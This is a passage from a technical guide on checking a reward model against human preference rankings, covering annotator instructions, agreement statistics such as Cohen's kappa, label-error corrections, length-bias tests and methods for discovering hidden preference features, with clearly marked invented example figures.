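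Annotators' written reasons are more useful for diagnosing reward models than they have been for training them. Wang and colleagues collected a written justification with every preference and trained some reward models to write one before choosing the better response. The best of these scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a similar model that only chose a response scored 90.0. Reasons can still be valuable in a pilot because people read them. At 30 seconds each, reasons for all 720 judgments take six hours.

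Tick-boxes are faster to fill in than free text and easier to count. The team can ask for free text on the first 30 pairs, group the reasons that recur, and turn them into a short list such as "wrong fact", "invented source", "ignored an instruction", "padding" and "agrees with the user's mistake". Annotators should tick the problems in both responses, including the winner, on every pair. If the team collects labels only where people disagree with the reward model, it can't tell whether padding, for example, is more common there than elsewhere.

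A list of boxes also gives annotators ideas. Someone who has just seen a box marked "padding" may start penalising length. The screen should therefore record the choice before it shows the boxes. For the invented batch, each judgment could go in this order:

1. Read the prompt and write one line on what the user wants.
2. Read both responses and make a graded choice, with ties allowed.
3. Write a sentence on why the other response lost.
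4. Tick the errors in each response.
5. If the prompt is factual, search for the main claims and confirm or change the choice.

Annotators first summarise the user's request before they rate anything, as contractors do in Project Lily. The summaries help the team work out why annotators disagree. If three annotators describe the request differently, the prompt is probably ambiguous, and the team shouldn't count a split vote as carelessness or as a fault in the reward model.

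Annotators don't always know why they chose a response. Someone won over by a confident tone may write that the response was "clearer" or "more accurate". Their reasons suggest possible failures, which the team still has to test.

### Instructions for when good qualities conflict

According to Cox, one Project Lily guide describes an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Annotators can't tell from that description which response to prefer when one is more helpful and the other more accurate.

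Wang and colleagues gave annotators an order of priority: following instructions, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. Suppose a user asks for a five-line summary of a drug trial, and one response has five lines but gives the wrong dose, while the other is fully correct but runs to seven lines. Their order favours the first, a choice many teams would consider dangerous. A team that cares most about accuracy should put correctness first and include an example like this in the instructions.

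Some of their other rules would help annotators notice common reward-model failures. Annotators should prefer responses that challenge a false premise in the prompt, and responses that express uncertainty when a question has no definite answer. These rules discourage flattery and false confidence, but the rankings no longer show what people would choose without guidance.

That cost is worth paying for accuracy, where the team already knows what it wants. It is harder to justify for length, where the team is trying to find out what people prefer. Wang and colleagues told annotators to choose the shorter response when two were otherwise tied. In the earlier example, annotators saw no difference in 18 of the 60 length pairs and divided the other 42 evenly. The result depends heavily on how they settle those ties:

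| How annotators settle the 18 ties | Wins for the longer response |
|---|---|
| At random | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Usually by picking the longer one (14 of 18) | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| Always by picking the shorter one | 21 of 60 (35%) |

One line about length in the instructions could make people seem to dislike long answers, so a team testing for length bias can leave length out. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* took a similar approach in its study of personalised responses, asking people for an overall preference without suggesting in the instructions that more personalisation was better.

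### Practice pairs and an early revision

Annotators need a few practice pairs with explained answers before they start the real work. Shi and colleagues began each session with a tutorial and an example they didn't use in the study. Around eight pairs would be enough to include a fluent wrong answer, a conflict between accuracy and instructions, and a genuine tie.

Annotators can also learn things from the examples that the team didn't intend. In Wang and colleagues' published examples of slight, clear and strong preferences, Response 1 wins all three times. In the first, the winner is also much longer, and the explanation lists its formatting and extra facts as strengths. An annotator could easily conclude that longer answers are better, although the guidelines penalise unnecessary length. In a practice set, Response 1 and Response 2 should win equally often, and the shorter response should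 win about half the time.

The instructions will still have gaps. The team can find most of them by having all its annotators judge the same 20 to 30 pairs and then reading the reasons they gave where they disagreed. If one annotator wrote "more complete" and another wrote "has a mistake", the instructions need to state whether completeness or correctness matters more. If an annotator misread the prompt, the screen layout may be the problem.

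These pairs should come from outside the 240, because labels made under the old instructions shouldn't be mixed with the rest. Three annotators judging 24 extra pairs adds 72 judgments, or 10%. At five minutes per judgment and $50 an hour, about the rate Tom's Hardware gives for Project Lily, the extra pairs cost $300, on top of $3,000 for the 240.

Whoever revises the instructions shouldn't see the reward model's scores. Otherwise they may be tempted to blame each disagreement between the annotators and the model on a gap in the instructions, then write a rule that removes it.

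After this revision, the instructions should stay fixed. One Project Lily reviewer said the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves, which would make rankings from different weeks hard to compare. If a serious problem appears halfway through the batch, the team can change the rule and have annotators re-rank the affected pairs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends periodic calibration tasks because annotators' standards can drift even when the instructions stay the same.

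## Checking the human rankings before judging the reward model by them

When the reward model scores one response higher and an annotator prefers the other, either could be wrong, or the responses may be too close in quality for either choice to be a mistake. Good screening and clear instructions reduce annotators' errors but don't eliminate them, so the team needs to find out how reliable the rankings are before comparing them with the reward model's scores.

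### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators choose the same response. Suppose two annotators in the invented batch judge the same 100 pairs:

| | Second picks left | Second picks right |
|---|---|---|
| First picks left | 38 | 12 |
| First picks right | 16 | 34 |

They agree on 72 pairs, but two people choosing at random would also agree on some. The first annotator picks left 50% of the time and the second 54%, so by chance they would both pick left on 27% of pairs and both pick right on 23%, which makes 50%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

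κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.72 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa is a version for three or more annotators.

If the two responses are randomly assigned to the left and right of the screen and annotators have to pick a winner, chance agreement is about 50%. Kappa is then roughly (2 × raw agreement) − 1, so it adds no information. It is more useful for ties and for tick-boxes that annotators rarely tick, but it can also mislead there. In *PairPref* (2026), two people checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5%, but kappa was 0 because chance agreement was also 99.5%. The team should report the counts along with kappa.

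### Repeated pairs and pairs with a known answer

Two annotators may disagree because one is careless or because they have different opinions. To tell these apart, the team can show each annotator some pairs a second time.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a test in which people compared the same pairs of responses twice. They preferred the same response again in 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first called it much better, but in only 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. Changing one's mind about a slight preference is therefore weak evidence of carelessness.

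The repeat rate is most informative when compared with the rate at which annotators agree with each other. Suppose annotators repeat their own choice on 90% of pairs but agree with each other on only 72%. If they all had the same opinions and differed only through random slips, the two rates would be about equal, so some of them must have different opinions. If both rates are 72%, slips alone could explain the disagreement. Annotators who remember their first answer will make the repeat rate look too high.

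Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, making up 5% to 8% of that person's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. A pilot is too small to meet both the count and the percentage. If six annotators share the 720 judgments equally, 5% to 8% is only 6 to 10 repeats each. With 20 each, the team would have 120 repeats, enough for a fair estimate of the group's consistency but only a rough one of any one person's.

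The team can also check for order effects by swapping the positions of the two responses in half the repeats and comparing the two halves. With 60 swapped and 60 unswapped repeats, this check can reliably detect only effects of about 25 percentage points or more.

Repeat tests won't catch an annotator who is consistent but wrong, such as someone who always picks the longer response, so the team also needs some pairs with a known answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) concludes that these pairs should look like ordinary ones and have an answer that almost every careful person would give. In the paper's experiments, pairs of this kind revealed annotators' behaviour better than traditional attention checks. A pair that divides careful people evenly is useless for this check, because careful annotators would give the same spread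 of answers as annotators tossing a coin.

Suppose a careful annotator gets each known answer right 95% of the time. If the team uses ten of these pairs and requires at least eight correct answers, about 99% of careful annotators will pass, and so will about 5% of those who choose at random.

Liu and colleagues used a reward model to help select their pairs. A pilot shouldn't select pairs with the model it is testing, because annotators who share that model's biases would then pass. Some of the correct responses should be shorter and plainer than the wrong ones, to catch annotators who judge by appearance. The team can also include pairs of identical responses, for which the right answer is a tie. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar responses were and gave identical ones the top score in 46 of 48 judgments.

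### How wrong labels hide a good reward model

Suppose each pair has a right answer, the human label is right with probability q, and the reward model is right with probability a. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

With a at 0.80 and q at 0.85, this is 0.68 + 0.03 = 0.71. The reward model is right on 80% of pairs but appears to be right on 71%. Solving for a reverses the effect:

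a = (measured accuracy + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

The team can estimate q from how often annotators agree. If two annotators are each right with probability q and their errors are independent, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 74.5% when q is 0.85. If they agree at rate A, then q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

The correction also magnifies uncertainty. If the reward model agrees with single annotators on 84 of 120 pairs, its measured accuracy is 70%, with an interval of 61% to 77%. With q at 0.85, the corrected accuracy is 79%, with an interval of 66% to 89%. That interval assumes q is known exactly, but the corrected accuracy would be 83% if q were 0.80 and 75% if q were 0.90. Better labels are more useful than a correction. The majority choice of three annotators with q at 0.85 is right 94% of the time, so a reward model with a true accuracy of 80% would have a measured accuracy of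 76%.

#### When people and the reward model make the same mistakes

A long, confident answer with an invented citation may fool both the annotators and the reward model. Without assuming independence, the formula is

measured accuracy = a + q − 1 + 2b

where b is the share of pairs on which both are wrong. With the same a and q, b is 0.03 if the errors are independent. If the reward model also gets every mislabelled pair wrong, b is 0.15 and measured accuracy is 95%. If their errors never overlap, it is 65%. The same reward model could therefore score anywhere from 65% to 95% against labels that are equally accurate overall.

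*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) found a similar problem in training. People's labelling errors depended on the text, so models could learn them. With more of these errors in the data, measured performance rose while true performance fell.

The team can't determine b from the rankings alone, so it needs better labels for some of the pairs. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) compares accuracy on original labels with accuracy on human-corrected labels, leaving out items whose right answer remained unclear. In a pilot, an expert could recheck 40 factual pairs with no time limit. These must include pairs on which the annotators and the reward model agree, because their shared mistakes are among those pairs.

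### What agreement rates are normal

In OpenAI's 2020 work on summarisation, researchers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the agreement rate was about 73% among the people who labelled the training data and 77% among a separate group.

Recent agreement rates are similar. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.43 overall, ranging from 0.50 for law to 0.35 for the arts. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, report 79% agreement on legal answers when ties count and 84% when they don't. But they had dropped every pair on which a human check contradicted the automatic preference, which probably removed many hard cases.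 Their agreement test also covered only 5% of 1,331 pairs.

Allowing more answers lowers raw agreement. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people who compared research ideas and could call a tie gave the same verdict on 44% of items but picked opposite winners on only 10%. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators choosing among four labels were unanimous on 39% of items. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators also chose among four labels and were unanimous on 70 of 100 items, but the paper describes that task as objectively decidable.

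The research-report paper treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper limit for any model trained on their labels. That is right only if every disagreement comes from a pair on which people are evenly split. If the experts instead make independent mistakes on pairs with a clear answer, each is right about 83% of the time. A perfect model would then agree with a single expert on 83% of pairs and with the majority of three on 92%. A reward model that scores 71% may have a little or a lot of room to improve, and repeating pairs helps to show how much.

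### Whether annotators have a preference at all

These calculations assume that annotators have a preference for the labels to record. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they often don't, and place responses on a spectrum from no signal to a strong one:

| Type of response | What lies behind it | Typical sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion, but the task requires an answer | Changes when the same item returns | Exclude it or give it less weight |
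| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Changes with the wording | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | Makes no sense for the item | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real value or taste, though perhaps not a settled one | Mostly survives repeats and rewording | Use it |

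One proposal is to check annotators' consistency in four ways: repeating an item, rewording it, changing the order, and comparing answers to different items about the same value. None of these checks catches an annotator who consistently takes "helpful" to mean something other than what the team intended. To find that kind of misunderstanding, the team has to interview annotators or compare how different groups respond.

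The researchers first tested these ideas on PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses. In 44 cases, the same person had given identical responses to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

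These proportions apply only to cases already selected for being inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of all annotations are non-attitudes. The researchers also inferred the types from the content and the scores, without asking the annotators.

Their other dataset came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

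#### The 18.6% of harm labels that flipped

The researchers then measured how inconsistent each annotator was. They divided the variance of the person's ratings within a harm theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected from random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half.

To see whether inconsistent annotators affected the final labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority label, with a rating of 50 as the threshold for harmful. They found that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

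The appendix gives a smaller effect than the headline figure of nearly one in five. Compared with using everyone's rankings, using only the more consistent half of the rankers flipped 17 of the 150 labels (11%), and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine the two. Even an 11% change is enough to matter in a pilot.

#### Does filtering remove minority views?

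The objection that filtering may remove minority views is serious here because the ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat their answers. Li and colleagues chose prompts ranging from benign to clearly harmful, so someone who judges each prompt on its details can get a higher ratio than someone who rates everything on a topic alike. The less consistent annotators were also more permissive, so filtering them out removes their point of view along with any noise.

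Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio. The filter is therefore less likely to target a particular social group, but it could still target an opinion. They also say it is unknown whether filtering improves reward models.

Statistical models that estimate annotators' reliability, such as those described in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), carry a similar risk. If a model infers reliability from how often an annotator agrees with the others, a consistent dissenter can look careless.

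Dropping disputed items can mislead too. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, the harm rate was 17.5% among responses that two annotators agreed on. Another rater judged the 143 disputed responses and found 57 harmful, which raised the overall rate to 23.6%.

A safer way to filter annotators in a pilot is to use only repeated comparisons and comparisons with known answers, and to fix the rule before anyone sees the reward model's scores. An annotator who consistently prefers short answers on repeated comparisons, when most others don't, has a minority view and should stay. The team can report the agreement rate with and without the annotators it removed. If the two rates differ by much, the team should read the removed judgments before trusting either rate.

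### Careless errors, unclear prompts and real differences

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why annotators disagree in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators preferred different responses, and not just slightly, on 39% and 24% of pairs. The researchers read samples of these pairs and labelled the likely causes, sometimes several for one pair. Apart from disputes over refusals, these were:

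| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, often in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. Reading the pairs only partly supports this. If someone clicks at random on a pair where one response is much longer, any resulting disagreement will look like a difference of taste about length. Nobody can tell random clicks from real preferences unless the same annotators rank some pairs more than once.

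A team can separate the causes of disagreement between annotators with a few extra judgments. An annotator who reverses their choice when shown the same comparison again, or who gets questions with known answers wrong, was probably careless. If annotators' one-line summaries show that they read the request differently, the team can add the missing detail and ask again. If annotators still disagree and stand by their choices, they probably want different things.

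What the team should do about a real difference depends on why it asked people in the first place. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

- Extension: annotators apply the designers' own judgment to more cases. If the team wants a certain house style, it can overrule an annotator who departs from it, and known answers are a fair test.
- Evidence: annotators help establish a fact. For a factual error, expertise matters and agreement is a good sign. If the fact in question is what a community thinks, the share on each side is the finding, and low agreement isn't a fault.
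- Authority: annotators decide on behalf of a wider population. They must be a random or representative sample, and the designers must have agreed to be bound by them.

Coyne recommends deciding this separately for each quality being judged. A team running a pilot might treat accuracy as a matter of evidence and house style as a matter of extension. Six hired annotators can't plausibly have authority over how a model should handle political questions.

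### Which disagreements count against the reward model

| What the team finds | How to treat the disagreement |
|---|---|
| Annotators agree, and their choice survives repeats and fact-checking | Count it as a reward-model error |
| One annotator fails repeats or known answers | Replace that person's judgment, then recount |
| Annotators understood the prompt differently | Set it aside and clarify the prompt |
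| Careful annotators are divided | Don't count the reward model's choice as wrong, but check its confidence |
| A fact-check shows the annotators' choice was wrong | Correct the label |

Zhang and colleagues found that one large reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, was overconfident on pairs that most annotators had called ties. On those pairs, it assigned the response it scored higher an average 76% chance of winning, compared with 84% on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner.

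Three annotators can't show how a wider population would divide on one pair. If 70% of people prefer A, the majority of three will choose B about 22% of the time. If people are evenly split, three annotators will be unanimous a quarter of the time. A single disagreement between the reward model and the annotators is weak evidence of a reward-model error, even when the vote is 3–0, so the team should look for the same error across many pairs.

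Having the same annotators rank more pairs won't make up for having too few annotators. If 20% of users hold a certain view, there is a 26% chance that none of six randomly chosen annotators holds it. The team can say that these annotators preferred shorter answers, but it needs a larger and more varied group to say that its users do.

Checking the human rankings against a second reward model may not reveal whose views are missing from them. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores of seven open reward models with survey answers from 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same groups best and worst. If a pilot's annotators all come from groups that reward models match well, the reward model will look better than it would to other users. The team should recruit some annotators from the groups it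 expects to serve and report their agreement with the reward model separately, even if there are too few of them for a firm comparison.

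## Comparing the reward model with the human rankings

Once the team has checked its annotators and corrected the labels that were clearly wrong, it freezes the rankings and looks at the reward model's scores. The comparison has five steps:

1. Score both responses in every pair, using the reward as the training code will deliver it.
2. Compute the agreement rate on the random pairs.
3. Plot agreement against the difference between the two scores.
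4. Split the agreement rate by features of the responses, such as length.
5. Read every pair in which the reward model confidently scored the losing response higher, and sort it as a model error, a human error or an open question.

A short script can do the first four steps in minutes, so most of the work is in the reading.

### Agreement on the random pairs

In the invented batch, at least two of the three annotators chose the same response in 108 of the 120 random pairs. The team sets the other 12 aside. The reward model gives the majority's choice the higher score in 76 of the 108 pairs, or 70%, with a 95% interval of 61% to 78%.

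Some disagreement between a reward model and preference labels is ordinary. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran an independent reward model over five public preference datasets. On four of them, the model scored the chosen response higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs.

The rate alone can't show whether the reward model is safe to train against. If most of the 32 disagreements involve the same feature, training will push the policy toward that feature, but if they have nothing in common, they won't push the policy in any particular direction.

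### Agreement by score difference

A reward model is calibrated if people choose the higher-scoring response as often as the Bradley-Terry formula implies. The team can check this by grouping the pairs by score difference (these results are invented too):

| Score difference | Pairs | Agreement implied by the scores | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 | 30 | 56% | 17 (57%) |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 36 | 73% | 25 (69%) |
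| 1.5 to 3 | 28 | 90% | 23 (82%) |
| Over 3 | 14 | 97% | 11 (79%) |

The scores imply about 82 agreements in total. The batch has six fewer, which could easily be chance. The problem is in the bottom two rows, where the scores imply about three disagreements but the batch has eight. A calibrated model would produce eight or more only about 1% of the time. The comparison also favors the reward model, because the formula predicts one annotator's choice, and the majority choice of three annotators is usually easier to predict.

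To summarise the table in one number, the team can fit

P(agreement) = σ(k × score difference)

A calibrated model has a k of 1, and a k of 0 means the score differences carry no information. Here the best fit is about 0.57, with an interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. At the best fit, a score difference of 3 corresponds to 85% agreement, compared with 95% for a calibrated model.

The team could multiply every score by 0.57, which would have the same effect on training as making the KL penalty 75% stronger. That would correct the average overconfidence, but it wouldn't change which response scores higher in any pair, so it can't fix a reward model that rewards the wrong feature.

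Some language-model judges name a winner but give no score. The team can run such a judge several times on each pair, showing the responses in both orders, and use the share of runs that pick the same response instead of the score difference.

### Agreement by length

The team planned to check length before it saw any rankings, so it splits the 108 pairs by whether people chose the longer or the shorter response:

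| People chose | Pairs | Reward model agrees | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The longer response | 54 | 46 | 85% | 73% to 92% |
| The shorter response | 54 | 30 | 56% | 42% to 68% |

A standard test for two rates divides the gap between them by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two agreement rates, p is the overall rate, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pairs. The gap is 0.296 and the standard error is 0.088, so z is 3.4. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur in about one batch in 1,300. Even if length was one of three planned tests, correcting for multiple testing makes little difference.

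The reward model's errors mostly favoured longer responses. People chose the longer response in 54 of the 108 pairs, and the reward model scored it higher in 70. Of the 32 disagreements, 24 were pairs where the reward model favoured the longer response.

Neither random labelling mistakes nor a link between length and quality fits the results. Random mistakes would lower both rates about equally, so they would produce a gap only by chance. A sound reward model might favour length if longer responses were usually better, and would then make more mistakes on the exceptions. But people chose the longer response exactly half the time, so length didn't help the model predict their choices.

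The result still doesn't prove that the reward model rewards length. Longer responses tend to have more headings, more examples and a more thorough tone, and the model may be responding to any of these. If the longer response also has more headings in 90 of the 108 pairs, only the other 18 can help distinguish a preference for length from a preference for headings. The annotators could also be at fault. If they got tired and missed useful material near the end of long answers, they would choose the shorter response too often, and a sound reward model would show the same gap.

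The 60 pairs with a large length difference help check whether the pattern is due to chance. In the invented results, 42 of them have a clear majority, and people chose the longer response in 21 and the shorter in 21. The reward model agrees with people on 19 of the pairs where they chose the longer response and 8 of the pairs where they chose the shorter. Chance is a poor explanation when the same pattern appears in separate pairs. Headings or tired annotators could still explain it, because these pairs have the same problem, and ruling them out requires edited pairs.

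### Do people prefer the highest-scored responses?

In the 60 top-against-median pairs, the reward model always ranks the top-scored response higher, so the agreement rate is how often people choose that response. Suppose 54 of these pairs have a clear majority, and people choose the top-scored response in 33 of them. The agreement rate is then 61%, with an interval of 48% to 73%. Suppose also that the reward model's scores imply an average agreement rate of 88%.

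The team can be confident that the reward model is overrating the top-scored responses, because 88% is far outside the interval. The interval also includes 50%, so people may not prefer those responses at all. Agreement should be higher here than on the random pairs, where the score differences are smaller, but it is 61% here and 70% on the random pairs. A drop of that size could be chance.

Length may be part of the reason. Suppose the top-scored response is the longer one in 40 of the 54 pairs. People choose it in 21 of those 40, and in 12 of the 14 where it is shorter. Fourteen pairs are too few to rely on, but the difference is in the same direction in the other two parts of the batch.

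If people had chosen the top-scored response in 47 of the 54 pairs, the team could reasonably use the reward model to pick the best of 15 responses. If they had chosen it in only 20, using the model this way would make the responses worse, and training on its scores probably would too.

### Sorting the confident disagreements

A score difference of 1.5 is a reasonable threshold for calling the reward model confident, because it gives the higher-scoring response an 82% chance of winning. Suppose the invented batch has 31 disagreements above this threshold: 8 among the random pairs, 6 among the length pairs and 17 among the top-against-median pairs.

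Two members of the team read all 31. At first they see only the prompt, the two responses and the results of any fact-checking, and each writes down which response is better and why. They then see which one the annotators chose and which one the reward model scored higher. If they saw this first, they could easily talk themselves into agreeing with one side.

| Verdict | Pairs | An invented example | What the team does |
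|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | 18 | The reward model prefers an answer that repeats its advice three times | Looks for a feature the errors share |
| Human error | 5 | Annotators chose an answer that cites a court case that doesn't exist | Corrects the label and recounts |
| Open question | 8 | One reply is warm and the other blunt, and the two readers disagree | Leaves it out of the error count |

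The corrected labels belong in a second agreement rate, reported beside the original one, because rechecking only the disagreements flatters the reward model.

The readers should also count the shared features in a similar number of confident agreements. A feature that is equally common in both groups probably isn't what causes the errors. Suppose the reward model favoured the longer response in 14 of the 18 model errors. This wouldn't be strong evidence of a length bias, because the model favours the longer response in 65% of the random pairs and 74% of the top-against-median pairs, so 12 or 13 out of 18 would be typical.

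### When the labels are at fault

When a reward model confidently disagrees with a human label, either may be wrong, and a third judge helps show which. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied a 435-million-parameter reward model on the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF. The model had trained on that dataset, yet it still disagreed with the human label on 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo then judged which response in each pair was more helpful or harmless.

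The researchers compared the model with an earlier version that had not trained on HH-RLHF. Where both versions matched the human label, GPT-4 Turbo also matched it 86% of the time. Where both contradicted the label, GPT-4 Turbo matched it only 34% of the time. (These rates must leave out the pairs on which it saw no difference, which were 73% of the dataset.)

Revel and colleagues conclude that noisy labels are partly responsible. They read the paired responses themselves and confirmed that many were hard to tell apart. But they also suggest that the two models may have learned similar ideas of helpfulness from similar text. For that reason, researchers running a pilot can use a language-model judge to choose which disagreements an expert should check first, but they shouldn't use it to decide whether the reward model or the human ranking was right.

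Djuhera and colleagues likewise attribute much of the disagreement in their datasets to the labels. They argue that some choices were arbitrary or between nearly identical responses. In HelpSteer, for example, the score differences cluster around zero. They filtered by prompt quality, reward and task type to build a dataset 30% smaller than the best of the original five. Models trained on it did better, with the average over 14 benchmarks rising from 53.96 to 56.04 for one model and from 59.56 to 62.05 for another.

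That improvement is only indirect evidence of bad labels. The new dataset also combined material from all five sources, and removing pairs based on the reward signal alone did not produce the gain. Nobody rechecked the disputed labels by hand. Some of the labels came from GPT-4, so the result doesn't apply directly to labels from human annotators.

The team should not use this filter in a pilot. If they drop every ranking that contradicts the reward model, the agreement rate will be 100% and they will find no reward-model failures.

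Labels can also record people's choices correctly and still be wrong for training. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found that users of Chatbot Arena tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of an answer with toxic or sexual content. A reward model trained on those votes scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. After the researchers reversed the 1,000 labels in which this pattern was strongest, a newly trained model scored 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere. A safer reward model would have disagreed with those users, so it would have scored worse when compared with their votes.

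### Searching for features nobody thought to check

The team's list of features included length from the start. Several methods search for features the team didn't list, though most were built for much larger datasets.

#### Asking a language model for principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes the method best suited to a small batch. A language model generates rules that would explain why people chose one response in each pair over the other, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining rule to every pair, and the final list contains the rules with the highest number of correct predictions minus incorrect ones. By default, the method drops any rule relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs.

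In one test, the researchers made 30 pairs from three simple rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, and the principles the method found often closely matched those rules. In another, they reversed the human labels on pairs from AlpacaEval, a dataset of 648 comparisons. GPT-4o wrote principles from 65 pairs and used them to predict the labels of 65 others. It matched 66% of the reversed labels, compared with 27% without principles. With 324 pairs in each set, the figures were 61% and 34%, so the larger sample had no obvious benefit.

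Reversing every label creates an unusually strong pattern, and a mild bias would be harder to find. The method can also return useless rules. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) reports one that favoured responses engaging with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. A list of rules also doesn't settle what to do when the rules conflict. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) gave a list of rules to a language-model judge and also took a majority vote of the same rules. The two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs.

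To audit the reward model, the team can run the method twice, once on the annotators' choices and once on the reward model's. On the invented random pairs, the rule "select the longer response" matches the annotators' choices 54 times and contradicts them 54 times, a net score of 0. It matches the reward model's choices 70 times and contradicts them 38 times, a net score of 32. Rules with very different scores in the two runs are worth testing.

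In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) have a language model propose reasons for choosing each response and condense them into named dimensions. This requires no human labels. But on language-model responses, 15 dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between responses, so a team that relied on them could miss a lot.

#### Regressing the scores on labelled features

Revel and colleagues also measured how much each feature adds to the reward. GPT-4 Turbo marked whether each response had each of 19 features, and the researchers fitted

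score = α + Σ (β × feature) + error

Each feature is 1 if the response has it and 0 if it doesn't. α is a separate constant for each prompt, so only pairs that differ in a feature help to estimate its β. After training on HH-RLHF, the β for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and the β for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Scores from the trained model ranged from −8.5 to 6.2, so two points is a substantial difference.

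This regression uses the reward model's scores and a language model's feature labels, with no human rankings, so the invented team can run it on all of its responses. It has 15 for each of at least 240 prompts, or at least 3,600 in total. Fitting 19 features to only 240 pairs would give very unreliable estimates. After running the regression, the team can use the human rankings to check the two or three features with the most surprising effects. It should also check a sample of the feature labels by hand, since Revel and colleagues found that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them.

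#### Learning the features from the responses

Movva and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder instead of a fixed list of features. This small neural network describes its input with a few active features from a larger set. The researchers first convert each response in a pair to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one embedding from the other. The autoencoder then describes the difference using 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair.

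A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what they have in common. Another model checks the description against 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard it if it doesn't predict where the feature appears. Finally, they test whether each remaining feature predicts people's choices after accounting for length.

Across seven large datasets, about 20 of the 32 descriptions passed the check on average. On five datasets, 43 of the method's top 50 features significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI, which missed the votes against refusals. This comparison used far more data than a pilot would have.

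A few hundred rankings are too few to detect the effects of most of these features. On Chatbot Arena, a refusal lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 points, and refusals appeared in 16% of pairs. If 31 points is the gap between the win rates of the refusing response and the other response in the pair, refusals lose about 65.5% of the time. By Lee's formula, detecting that effect takes about 110 pairs with a refusal, or nearly 700 random pairs. A team could still learn the features from its unranked pool and then give annotators pairs that contain a suspicious feature.

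The method would probably miss factual errors, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers partly for this reason. The method's descriptions can also mislead. In one dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points, but many of the prompts had nothing to do with the environment, such as a request for outfits for a formal event, so the annotators weren't necessarily hostile to it.

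#### Looking inside the reward model

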